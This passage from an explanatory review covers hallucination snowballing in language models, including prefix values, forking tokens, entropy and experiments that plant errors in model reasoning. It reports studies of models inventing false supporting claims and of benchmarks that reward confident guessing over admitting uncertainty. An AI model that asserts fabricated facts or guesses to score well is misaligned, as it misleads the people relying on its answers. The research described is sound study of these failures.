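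Models do sometimes have such a bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models, including GPT-4o, questions about legal texts. When he turned a choice between two labels into a yes-or-no question in English, the answers equivalent to "No" increased by 31 to 203 percent, depending on the model. Most of the models also said "No" more often when he asked whether they disagreed with a statement, although "No" then meant the opposite. He found no consistent pattern in German or Polish. His results are a reason to run the control, but they don't provide an estimate of b for GPT-4 in 2023 because his models were newer and his texts were all legal.

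The questions about primes are the most vulnerable to a bias towards "No", which is the wrong answer to "Is 9,677 prime?" but the right answer to "Is 9,677 divisible by 13?" A model that always began with "No" and then made up a factorisation would get every prime question wrong and reject every false factor. Its measured snowballing rate would be 100%, even if it knew nothing about the numbers. GPT-4 came close to this pattern in the March 2024 rerun, when it called 494 of the 500 primes composite and then rejected its false claims in 478 of those cases.

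Including composite numbers in a test of primes shows how strongly a model favors one answer. Chen and colleagues found that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 called almost every number composite. It was right about nearly all the composites but only about 2 percent of the primes. Its overall accuracy was 51 percent, about what guessing would achieve, but this score depended on the mix of numbers and would have fallen to about 2 percent if the test had included only primes or risen to nearly 100 percent with only composites.

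Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) put the same three kinds of question to 14 models from 2023 and 2024 as part of *HALoGEN*, a set of tests for hallucination. GPT-4 got 86 percent wrong and Llama-3-70B 87 percent. RedPajama-3B, a much smaller and weaker model, had the lowest error rate, 39 percent. It is unlikely to be better at arithmetic or finding routes, so its default answers probably just happened to match the correct ones more often. Ravichander and colleagues did not repeat the second stage, so their results confirm the high error rates but not the snowballing.

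The flight and senator results are harder to explain by a bias toward "No". A model that always said "No" would have answered all of those questions correctly in the first stage, but GPT-4 said "Yes" to 88 percent of the flight questions. It then usually said "No" when asked about the flight it had invented. It also accepted some claims in the second stage. In one check about a senator, it correctly confirmed that John P. Hale had represented New Hampshire before denying that he had attended the University of Pennsylvania. In another, it wrongly confirmed that Willis Smith had attended Dartmouth. A bias toward "No" could therefore have inflated the 87 percent, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

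Chen and colleagues also found a wrong first answer that did not snowball. When they asked the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 whether 17,077 is prime, it began with "No", worked through the steps correctly and concluded that the number is prime. They describe answering "No" first as a tendency of that version, but they don't report how often it then reasoned correctly.

### Why a model makes the first false statement

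Snowballing requires a false statement to start from. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why models make such statements at all. They compare writing with a sorting task in which half of the statements are valid and half are false. Any language model can do this sorting if it accepts every statement to which it gives a probability above some threshold. They prove that

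rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes − two correction terms

One correction term is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones, and the other is small when the model's probabilities are well calibrated, as they tend to be after initial training on text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern that would help with the sorting. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least 20 percent of birthday facts wrong after initial training.

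Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but developers' tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so guessing always has a better expected score than abstaining. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. If a wrong answer loses nine points, a right one earns one point and "I don't know" scores zero, guessing improves the expected score only when the model is more than 90 percent confident. Such a rule would discourage a model that is unsure about 9,677 from opening with a verdict.

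This theory is consistent with the argument about limited computation. Kalai and colleagues show that some errors are unavoidable when a type of model cannot represent the distinction it needs. Their example is an old kind of model that used only the previous two words. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it could not choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind" because the relevant word was too far back. Similarly, a transformer that has to give a verdict before working through a long problem lacks the computation it needs.

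The two accounts differ on how much the prefix contributes to errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that, statistically and "ignoring computation", writing one word at a time is no more significant for a model than for a human speaker. Zhang and colleagues base their explanation on that computation. The accounts are compatible because the theory of Kalai and colleagues sets a lower limit on errors, and a particular design can add more. Their theory also counts an answer as a single error whether it contains one falsehood or five, so it does not address whether the first leads to the others.

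The two accounts conflict more directly over what it means when a model rejects its own claim. Kalai and colleagues argue that producing a valid statement is harder than judging whether one is valid. If so, a model might make false claims that it could later reject even when it had no earlier verdict to defend. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues would have needed to compare the claims with similar ones that the model made without first giving a verdict.

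### Why later text follows it

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, offer a more general explanation of why false text follows from earlier text. They argue that particular groups of tokens, which need not be next to each other, make particular outputs more likely. For a group s in the input and an output o, they define the strength of the association as

Ψ(o, s) = log [ P(o given s) / P(o) ]

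For example, if a name appears in 1 percent of all answers but in 8 percent of those to prompts containing a certain phrase, Ψ is log 8. If the groups occur independently, the associations of all the groups in a text add up, and the model hallucinates when the total for a false output exceeds the total for the true one. Sun and colleagues present this as an intuition, not a rigorous proof.

In one example, a prompt describes a successful singer born in New York and asks the model to name him. Adding the sentence "he never watched the Lion King" makes the small model Olmo-7B more likely to name Elton John, who wrote songs for that film but was not born in New York. Snowballing can be explained the same way, because a false premise or a repeated wrong answer adds to the associations that favour further false output. Words such as "not prime" would make a factorisation more likely because the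 two often occur together in the training text.

This is compatible with the idea that models tend to write text consistent with what they have already written, since they may have learned consistency as an association in training. But associations between specific words can't easily explain the invented flight from K to G. The researchers assigned the letters to the cities at random, so nothing in the training text linked K to G in particular, yet the model wrote the one flight needed to support its answer. If an association caused this, it must have been more abstract, such as the way a complete route usually follows the word "Yes".

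Sun and colleagues tested their account partly on the questions about primes and senators. They searched each prompt for the tokens most responsible for a false output, kept those tokens and replaced the other half of the prompt. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters still produced the same false output 70.4 percent of the time for primes and 42.9 percent of the time for senators. Tokens chosen by the best competing method reproduced it 39.3 and 11.1 percent of the time. This supports the claim that a few tokens can trigger a hallucination. However, the tokens came from the user's question and not from the model's own earlier words, so the experiment does not test snowballing directly. (Whether a model treats its own errors differently from a user's is the subject of research on the self-correction blind spot.)

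### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model can reason before it answers, which removes one of the two conditions for snowballing. The step-by-step prompt greatly reduced errors, which suggests that reasoning first should help with the questions about primes and flights. In the running-sum experiment by Sinha and colleagues, reasoning also stopped errors in earlier turns from causing new ones. But a false claim early in the reasoning can still influence what comes after it.

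*Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes both outcomes in a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. When a mathematics problem contained an irrelevant statement, the model sometimes used the statement and then tried to correct the mistake in later steps. In other cases, the later steps drew on the faulty ones and led to a wrong answer.

*Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often false claims recurred in chains of thought. When given three pieces of false information, the model adopted only about 26 percent of it. Even so, 18 percent of the claims in those chains were hallucinated, compared with less than 1 percent in the control cases, and the model repeated the key false claims about ten times on average.

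A model can check a factorisation by multiplying, but it can check a half-remembered date only against its own memory, so questions of fact leave more room for snowballing than arithmetic does. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b tried to recall when an AI association had honoured a researcher. With more reasoning, the model went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of that year, which was wrong, and made up supporting details. This looks like snowballing, although it is a single case and the model's growing confidence suggests that it may have come to treat the claim as true.

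Vision models can also build on a false premise. In *MM-Snowball* (2026), a simulated user asks about something that is not in an image, then asks follow-up questions that assume it is there. Models tend to stay consistent with the false conversation even though the image contradicts it. Because the first falsehood comes from the user, a tendency to agree with people could also contribute.

A repeated false claim counts as snowballed only if the model rejects it when asked about it separately. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports that one model kept repeating a false sentence and failed to give a valid answer. Another model gave an answer that didn't match its own reasoning. It concluded that Freddie Keppard had founded a jazz group called the Red Hot Peppers, but then named Fred Hager in its answer.

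## Which tokens decide where an answer goes?

GPT-4's answer about 9,677 went wrong at its first word, but in most answers the token that caused the error is harder to find. A false statement in the middle may follow from a token generated a hundred tokens earlier. To find that earlier token, researchers compare the model's chance of reaching a correct answer just before each token with its chance just after it.

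### Measuring prefix value

The prefix value is the share of sampled continuations from a given prefix that end in a correct answer. One can estimate it by cutting an answer at several points, having the model finish it from each cut, say, 16 times, and counting the correct results. In the invented example below, a model has to work out how much water is left in a tank that starts with 240 litres and loses a quarter of it on Monday and a third of the rest on Tuesday. The correct answer is 120 litres, but the model answered 100.

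| Text added before the cut | Correct continuations | Estimated prefix value |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | 12 of 16 | 75% |
| "On Monday the tank loses 60 litres," | 13 of 16 | 81% |
| "which leaves 180." | 12 of 16 | 75% |
| "On Tuesday it loses a third of" | 11 of 16 | 69% |
| "240," | 2 of 16 | 13% |
| "which is 80 litres," | 1 of 16 | 6% |
| "so 100 litres remain." | 0 of 16 | 0% |

The value drops sharply at "240", where the model should have written "180". The arithmetic after that is correct, since a third of 240 is 80 and 180 − 80 is 100.

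The small changes in the first four rows are probably noise. If the true value is v, an estimate from n continuations has a standard error of √(v(1 − v)/n). For v = 75 percent, that is about 11 percentage points with 16 continuations and 1.4 with 1,000.

A simple rule limits where a large drop can happen. The value before a token is the average of the values after each token the model might write, weighted by their probabilities:

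V(prefix) = Σ P(w | prefix) × V(prefix + w)

In the toy table about 9,677, this is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 95% = 44%. A token with probability p can lower the value by at most 1 − p, because the other tokens, which could have led to something better, have a combined probability of only 1 − p. A token with a 99% probability can therefore lower the value by at most one percentage point. A large drop can happen only where other tokens had substantial probability or when the model happens to sample an improbable token.

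### Forks in the text

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-3.5's answers for forking tokens, which abruptly change how likely each final answer is. They recorded one answer to each question. At each position in that answer, they tried every token with a probability of at least 5 percent and sampled 30 continuations from it. They then tracked the share of each final answer, correct or not, and used a statistical test to look for abrupt changes. The method uses about a million tokens per answer, so they applied it to only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

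One question required GPT-3.5 to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia". From then on, it was almost certain to answer Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. It then falsely claimed that she had appeared in the film in question. This resembles snowballing, although Bigelow and colleagues did not check whether the model would reject the second claim in a separate session.

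Other forks came late or looked harmless. In a physics problem, GPT-3.5 wrote an equation that works out to 8.9 m/s², the correct option, but then gave the result as 9.8, the familiar figure for gravity on Earth. For the first digit, "9" had a probability of 54 percent and "8" had 29 percent. In a word problem about electricity use, the most likely final answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis or wrote "by". The parenthesis held only information that the solution did not need, so a search for false statements would not have found this fork.

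The test found at least one abrupt change in 63 percent of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of four names, 43 percent for MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects), and 27 percent for GSM8K. It found none in a simple task about coin flips. Most of the changes in GSM8K and in HotpotQA, the source of the question about the actress, were near the middle of the answer, while many of those in MMLU were close to the end.

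With only 30 continuations per token, some apparent forks could be noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated the analysis on two models with 8 billion parameters, using 200 continuations per token or sentence, and 1,000 for two of the questions. The share of continuations reaching each final answer fluctuated throughout the text when they used 20 continuations, but was nearly smooth with 1,000, apart from a few sharp changes. The noise shrank with the square root of the number of continuations, as the standard error formula predicts. Most tokens therefore make almost no difference to the outcome.

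Cutting the text at wide intervals is also risky because it can miss forks. When Bigelow and colleagues took 30 continuations at every sixteenth token instead of every fourth, their error near forks more than doubled, and they judged that they had effectively missed the fork. Cutting after each paragraph can show that the value has dropped, but not which token caused the drop.

### Entropy, a cheaper signal

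Since a model computes the probabilities of the next token anyway, researchers can look for uncertain positions without sampling any continuations. The usual measure is token entropy:

H = −Σ p × log p

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more of them. With natural logarithms, the choice between "No" at 0.6 and "Yes" at 0.4 has an entropy of 0.67.

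*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME problems. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01, which corresponds to a leading token with a probability of about 99.9 percent. Only 20 percent were above 0.672, and the toy choice between "No" and "Yes" would fall just inside that group. The words with the highest average entropy often connect steps of reasoning, such as "wait", "however", "since" and "suppose". Those with the lowest tend to be word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas.

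Wang and colleagues tested whether the uncertain tokens steer the reasoning by changing the temperature for those tokens alone. Lowering it hurt accuracy much more than lowering the temperature for all the other tokens. Raising it gave much better results than raising the temperature for the other tokens, a change that could turn the output into nonsense.

They also trained models by reinforcement learning, updating them on only the 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy. Qwen3-8B did about as well as with ordinary training, and the larger Qwen3-32B scored 11 percentage points higher on AIME 2025 than it did with ordinary training. Training on only the other 80 percent made performance much worse. This is good evidence that most choices about an answer's direction occur at a minority of tokens, though a fifth of a long answer is still thousands of tokens. It does not show that every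 uncertain token is a point where the answer could change direction.

Entropy measures uncertainty about the next word, but the outcome may not depend on that word. A model may give "so" and "therefore" similar probabilities when both lead to the same result. It can also give one word almost all the probability when the choice does affect the outcome. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, trained two small models on graph puzzles like the star-shaped one described earlier, in which the first step is a choice between branches. As training went on, the models assigned increasingly high probabilities to the branches they chose, and by the end those probabilities were very high for wrong branches as well as right ones.

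A fork is hard to detect by entropy or prefix value when the model is 99 percent certain to take the wrong branch. The entropy is low, and the prefix value barely changes because the model already had almost no chance of success. To see where the other branch leads, someone would have to write it into the text, but the 5 percent threshold in *Forking Paths* would exclude a branch that unlikely.

### Does the first step decide the answer?

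Testing every token takes a lot of compute when a model reasons for thousands of them. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested larger pieces of the reasoning. Two reasoning models, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and Qwen3-8B, attempted each of 60 AIME problems 64 times. The researchers counted everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step. To grade it, they ended the reasoning there, made the model answer immediately and checked the answer.

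The DeepSeek model's final accuracy was on average 40 percent lower when its first step was wrong than when that step was right, and the pattern for Qwen3-8B was similar. The correlation between a correct first step and a correct final answer was 0.60.

A correlation like this could arise even if the first step had no influence on the final answer, because a hard question makes both more likely to be wrong. Suppose the first step and the final answer are each right 90 percent of the time on an easy question and 10 percent of the time on a hard one, and are independent within each question. If we pool equal numbers of attempts at the two questions, the final answer is right 82 percent of the time after a correct first step and 18 percent after a wrong one, a 64-point gap due entirely to difficulty.

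To deal with this, Liao and colleagues removed the questions that the model always or never solved, which left 38 for the DeepSeek model. They sorted the remaining questions into three groups by final accuracy: up to 33 percent, 33 to 67 percent, and above 67 percent. The drop was 43 percent in the hardest group and 33 percent in the easiest.

Questions within a group still differ in difficulty, but in the hardest group none has a final accuracy above 33 percent. If the first step made no difference on any question, accuracy after a correct first step would be an average of those figures, so the gap between correct and incorrect first steps could be at most 33 points. If the reported 43 percent means percentage points, it is too large for difficulty alone to explain. If it means a relative drop, such as from 21 to 12 percent, difficulty alone could explain it. Comparing correct and incorrect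 first steps within each question would show whether the first step itself makes a difference.

Such a comparison would show that the text of the first step matters, since the prompt is the same in every attempt. It still would not show that a mistake in that text is to blame. A model may have set up the right equations but not solved them when it writes "Alternatively". If it then has to answer immediately, it will probably be wrong, and the first step counts as incorrect although it contains no error. (Writing a known mistake into the first step is a more direct test, which Liao and colleagues also carried out.)

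### Evidence that errors come later

Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *The First Few Tokens Are All You Need*. For each of 500 mathematics questions, they took one attempt that ended correctly and one that didn't, and estimated prefix values along both using 32 continuations from each cut. This controls for difficulty better than grouping does, because both attempts answer the same question.

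For a Qwen mathematics model, the value after four tokens was 85.7 percent in successful attempts and 86.1 percent in failed ones. The two stayed very close for the first 16 tokens, in which models typically restate the problem or set up their first step, and then separated. For Llama-3.1-8B, the value in successful attempts rose from 54.2 percent at the start to 96.2 percent by token 512, while in failed attempts it fell substantially. Ji and colleagues conclude that errors occur mostly in the later stages.

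The two curves had to separate eventually, because a finished answer is either right or wrong, so the useful evidence is how long they stay together. If one failed attempt in ten had lost all chance of success by token 4, the average for failed attempts would have been about 9 points lower. Fatal errors in the first four tokens must therefore be rare on these questions. The averages can't show whether individual attempts failed at a single token, because sudden drops at different positions would average out to a gradual decline.

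Much of the disagreement with Liao and colleagues comes from measuring position in different units. The flawed first steps that they later collected from the same DeepSeek model averaged 1,355 tokens, so nearly everything Ji and colleagues call "later" would fall within a first step of that length. An error at token 300 is late in a 500-token solution but very early in a 10,000-token chain of thought.

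### When failures start

In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) located the errors themselves by splitting a model's reasoning into segments at the blank lines. Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each segment was valid, and people checked its judgments. The researchers defined the start of a failure as the point where an invalid segment follows a valid one. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a very small reasoning model, on problems from two math competitions, AIME and the easier AMC.

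More than 85 percent of failures started in the first 30 percent of the text. In 43.5 percent of the attempts, only one segment was invalid, and the rest followed plausibly from it.

But failed attempts also tend to run longer, mostly after the error, which makes the error look earlier when its position is measured as a share of the attempt's length. If a solution normally takes 4,000 tokens, a mistake at token 2,000 is halfway through, but it is only a quarter of the way through if the model continues to token 8,000. The 85 percent figure therefore partly reflects how long models continue after an error. Measuring position in tokens, or as a share of the length of successful attempts on the same problem, would avoid this.

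Zhu and colleagues also found that average entropy rose sharply in the segment where a failure started. They then returned to the last valid segment before each failure and sampled other continuations. In more than 20 percent of cases, at least one continuation reached the correct answer, so those failures were avoidable.

In the remaining cases, which may be nearly 80 percent, no continuation succeeded even though the text so far contained no error. The prefix value there was probably already low. With 16 continuations, for example, a prefix with a value of 10 percent would give at least one correct answer about 81 percent of the time. Some of these problems must simply have been too hard, as the model solved only 20 percent of the AIME problems from 2024. In others, it may have chosen a poor approach before it wrote anything false. Either way, the first false statement often isn't the point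 where the model lost its chance. (Restarting from an earlier point can therefore fail if it doesn't go back far enough.)

### When the model had the right answer

A drop in prefix value shows that a model could have answered correctly. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, looked for similar evidence in the probabilities at the token where the answer begins, which they call the commitment step. They asked each of nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models 3,000 short factual questions. For each question, they added up the probabilities of all the tokens that begin an accepted form of the correct answer.

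In one example, the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 24 percent, "C" 13 percent and "St" 12 percent, so the accepted forms had about 50 percent in total. But greedy decoding chose "Mos", which had 31 percent, because no single correct token had a higher probability.

The paper defines a commitment failure as a wrong answer given even though the possible first tokens of the correct answer had a combined probability of at least 20 percent. The table's last column counts the clearest cases, in which the model's first token did not match any form of the correct answer.

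| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | First token already wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,054 | 577 (28%) | 157 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,018 | 657 (33%) | 178 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 114 |

Larger models made fewer mistakes, but commitment failures increased both as a share of the mistakes and in absolute number.

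Most commitment failures are weak evidence that the model knew the answer. In about 80 percent of them, the wrong answer starts with the same token as the right one. If the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", the first token counts as correct, but its probability may have come from Levine rather than Smith. The other failures make up only 3 percent of wrong answers in the smallest models, 6 percent in Qwen2.5-72B and 10 percent in Llama-3.1-70B. Even in those, a first token such as "C" could begin many other names.

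Larger models were more confident in a wrong choice only when they had been trained to follow instructions. In the clearest cases, the average probability of the wrong first token rose from 33 to 49 percent between the smallest and largest instruction-trained Llama models, and from 31 to 57 percent for Qwen. In base models, which have not had this training, it stayed at about 30 percent at every size. Yeom and colleagues conclude that the training makes larger models commit more strongly to an answer, right or wrong.

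They also had Qwen3.5-9B answer 500 questions in full sentences, where the answer itself can start partway through. On average, entropy peaked at the commitment step for both right and wrong answers. In individual answers, however, the token with the highest entropy was the commitment step only 20 percent of the time, and within one token of it 32 percent of the time. Entropy can therefore narrow the search for a deciding token, but finding it requires sampling continuations.

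### What "early" should mean

For a short factual answer, the first token is usually the deciding one, because models trained to follow instructions start with the answer itself, as GPT-4 did with its "No". When a model writes out its reasoning, the deciding token comes later. In GPT-3.5's answers, it was token 34 for Mia Sara and close to the end for 9.8 m/s². Ji and colleagues compared the openings of right and wrong attempts and found them equally good.

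Counting from the first deciding point, where the prefix value drops by more than sampling noise and does not recover, is therefore more useful. In the tank problem, that point is the token "240", even though it comes in the second sentence. An error there counts as early because the rest of the answer depends on it. Some failed answers have no deciding point because the model had almost no chance of success from the start, so the prefix value could not drop much.

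This also affects how to interpret experiments with planted mistakes. A researcher who writes a false statement into the first line chooses its position, but a model's own errors may arise hundreds of tokens later, at points where it was already uncertain.

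## What happens when a mistake is written into the start of a model's answer?

Prefilling lets an experimenter choose where a mistake appears. For example, an experimenter could test whether the word "No" leads a model to invent factorisations by starting some of its answers about 9,677 with "No" and others with "Yes", letting the model finish them, and comparing the results.

Researchers usually start with problems that the model can solve, because a planted mistake can't do much harm to an answer that would have been wrong anyway. They take the start of a correct answer, change one thing in it, and sample several continuations from both versions. The harm is the difference between the two prefix values:

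harm = V(unchanged prefix) − V(changed prefix)

In the tank problem, the unchanged prefix could end with "On Tuesday it loses a third of 180" and the changed one with "a third of 240". If 14 of 16 continuations are correct after "180" and 2 of 16 after "240", the mistake lowers accuracy by 75 percentage points. Comparing the changed prefix with an empty one would give a different figure, because the correct work before the mistake also affects whether the model answers correctly.

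### Design choices that affect the result

Some experiments insert an error, while others reuse the opening of an answer in which the model went wrong on its own. The flawed text can be one line or a thousand tokens long, and it can come before the model starts working on the problem or when it has nearly finished. It may be written in the model's own style or another writer's. It can appear in the model's unfinished turn, as in true prefilling, or in the user's message, where the model may treat it as someone else's work to check.

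The effect also depends on whether the altered text states an answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models complete worked solutions to GSM8K problems and corrupted one third of the steps, for instance by swapping plus and minus signs or raising numbers by one. Corrupting the last third lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B, a small model, by 76 points. When Garcia first removed the closing line that stated the answer, the same kind of corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so most of the harm had come from changing the stated answer rather than the calculation.

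Garcia also tried the reverse, leaving the reasoning correct but adding a wrong final answer. Models with about 7 billion parameters then got almost every problem wrong. The effect was weaker in larger models. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, gave the added answer 30 percent of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B did so about 1 percent of the time. An opening such as "No, 9,677 is not prime" therefore tests something different from "a third of 240", which gets one step wrong but states no answer.

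Garcia recommends checking how often the model succeeds with no worked solution. If it does just as well from the question alone, it may be ignoring the planted text. Its correct answers would then not be evidence that it found and repaired a mistake.

Interrupting a model can also distort the result. Some researchers cut the reasoning short and insert a phrase to force an immediate answer, much as Liao and colleagues did to grade first steps. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) reports that models do worse this way than when continuing freely from the same prefix, because the inserted phrase is unlike anything they would write at that point. For models in thinking mode, the difference fell below 5 points once the prefix contained 70 percent of the reasoning. Free continuation is therefore the fairer test early in the text, which is the part that matters most for this topic.

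### Openings from answers that failed

*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) used errors that the models made naturally. Three reasoning models, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and the larger QwQ-32B, each wrote 32 answers to every AIME 2024 problem. For each model, the researchers picked ten problems that it solved only some of the time and randomly chose one wrong answer to each. They kept the first 15 percent of each wrong answer's tokens and had the same model continue from there 16 times.

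When their answers began with a mistake, the models' accuracy was nearly 20 points lower than when they answered the same problems from scratch (19.88 points for the 14-billion-parameter model). The researchers call this the "Prefix Dominance Trap" because a fairly short opening made the whole answer more likely to fail.

Using the same problems on both sides of the comparison rules out difficulty as the cause. But a random opening from a failed answer need not contain a mistake, because the model may have gone wrong later. Suppose half of a model's openings to a problem have a prefix value of 80 percent and half have 20 percent. Its overall accuracy is then 50 percent. Four in five failed answers begin with one of the weaker openings and one in five with a stronger one, so openings from failed answers have an average value of 32 percent. In general, if v is the model's overall accuracy on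 the problem,

gap = Var(V) / (1 − v)

where Var(V) is the variance of the prefix values. In this example the gap is 0.09/0.5, or 18 points. If every opening had the same value, there would be no gap, however many answers failed. A gap of 20 points therefore shows that some openings were already much worse than others after 15 percent of the text. It also understates how bad the worst ones were, since the average includes openings that had nothing wrong with them.

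With only ten openings per model, a few unusual ones could have shifted the average considerably. Longer openings gave a similar picture, however. When the researchers used the first 30 percent of failed answers, only 28.75 percent of the 14-billion-parameter model's continuations were correct. Openings from successful answers helped but did not guarantee success: with 15 percent of a correct answer in place, the same model was right 74.38 percent of the time. (The main purpose of the study was to test whether parallel attempts could help each other recover.)

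Other studies also find that the damage appears early. In *Re²* (2026), continuing from the first 20 percent of a wrong answer significantly lowered accuracy for most wrong answers. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026), a misleading prefix of 30 percent reduced a base model's accuracy from 50.3 to 38.3 percent. Both papers report that longer prefixes do more harm. Some of that increase is inevitable, because accuracy is zero once the prefix contains the whole wrong answer.

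These results don't conflict with what Ji and colleagues found after 16 tokens, because 15 percent of a long chain of thought can be more than a thousand tokens.

One of the bad openings shows how hard it can be to blame a failure on a particular sentence. The problem is to find the greatest number that is smaller than the square of the diagonal BD in every rhombus whose corners lie on a given hyperbola. That number is a lower limit, but the opening gives the goal as finding an upper limit. The model later dropped this false goal and looked for a lower limit, but it failed for another reason. It left out the condition that the other diagonal must also reach the curve, and so answered 80 instead of 480.

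### One changed step in a correct chain

Results are much more favourable when errors are injected. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems, all of which every model had solved. They cut each model's own successful chain of thought at about 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of its length and made one of seven changes. The model then continued each altered chain eight times, which produced about 2.9 million continuations in all.

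Six of the changes altered only the last step before the cut, and the seventh paraphrased everything up to that point. The table lists each change and its effect on the length of the chain, not counting the inserted text. The medians are across the nine models.

| Change | Median change in length | Phi-4-reasoning-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the whole chain so far | −37% | +331% |
| Add a correct step by another model | +6% | +404% |
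| Add a wrong step | +16% | +390% |
| Insert random characters | +18% | +502% |
| Add a false mathematical fact | +20% | +392% |
| Switch to reasoning about another topic | +35% | +441% |
| Insert a paragraph from Wikipedia | +158% | +625% |

The models usually recovered almost perfectly. Earlier changes did more harm than later ones, perhaps because a reasoning chain that is 90 percent complete often already contains the answer. The smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, recovered least well.

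The main measure counts a problem as a success if at least five of the eight continuations are correct, so it can hide moderate harm. If a change lowered the prefix value from 100 to 80 percent on every problem, about 94 percent of the problems would still pass. But Von Recum and colleagues also counted the problems on which all eight continuations were correct, and those scores were generally high too.

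A further test on the logic problems measured the accuracy of individual continuations. After one wrong step was inserted 30 percent of the way through the chain, the smallest model was right 63.4 percent of the time and the other eight between 94.2 and 99.8 percent. After five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between consecutive wrong steps, the smallest model's accuracy fell to 45.6 percent, while QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B were still above 99 percent. These results don't include unaltered chains, so some of the smallest model's failures may have had nothing to do with the inserted steps, since a model that solves a problem once may not solve it every time.

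Some of the planted steps may also have been harmless. A language model was told to write steps that were plausible but wrong, but the paper's example is correct. In that problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number that is 12 less than nine times the original. The planted step says that the new number is 500 plus the original, and that it is 12 less than nine times the original. One example can't show how often this happened, but every harmless step makes recovery look easier than it is.

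Recovery usually made the chain longer. In the median model, a wrong step added 16 percent to the chain's length, and an irrelevant paragraph from Wikipedia added 158 percent. The mean increase after a wrong step was 58 percent, but this is misleading because it includes Phi-4-reasoning-plus. That model's chains grew to about five times their original length even after a correct step, when there was no error to fix.

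Von Recum and colleagues also had one model continue another's reasoning after the change. When QwQ-32B continued chains that the smallest model had begun, it passed 97.1 percent of the problems. When the smallest model continued QwQ-32B's chains, it passed 67.1 percent, hardly more than the 65.3 percent it passed when continuing its own. In this experiment, the ability of the model that continued the reasoning mattered much more than which model had begun it.

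### What rewording removes

A model often reacts to a planted step with a phrase such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right". Von Recum and colleagues used a language model to check which of the 20 sentences after each change expressed doubt about the earlier reasoning. In unaltered chains, 15.3% of sentences did. The share rose sharply after irrelevant text or errors and returned to normal within about five sentences. It was slightly higher in chains that reached a correct answer, so doubt may help, but many chains that contain it still reach a wrong one.

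Rewording had the opposite effect, reducing the share of doubtful sentences to 0.068 in the reworded text. The models continued in the same confident style, with a share of 0.076, and seven of the nine also wrote shorter chains. Although rewording was meant to preserve the content, it lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, including the planted errors.

Von Recum and colleagues conclude that expressions of doubt are an important means of recovery. The experiment supports this but can't isolate it, because rewording changes much more than the doubtful phrases. It also replaces everything before the cut, while the other changes affect a single step. When GPT-5.1 compared 100 original and reworded chains from each subject, it judged 93 percent of the pairs in mathematics, 92 percent in logic and 98 percent in science to be equivalent, so a few had lost something. Deleting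 only the doubtful sentences, or adding them to a confident chain, would be a more direct test. (They did try adding "Wait" after each change.)

### Different kinds of mistake

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, compared five kinds of change to solutions of GSM8K problems, using 100 problems for each kind. They gave 13 models the first few steps of a solution, either correct or altered, and asked them to complete it. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the altered and correct versions.

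| Change | Average of 13 models | Ministral 3B | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong result in an equation | −18.0 | −58 | −7 | +1 | +1 |
| A result in another unit | −8.6 | −33 | −8 | −2 | −3 |
| A false claim attributed to the problem's author | −2.8 | −7 | 0 | +1 | −4 |
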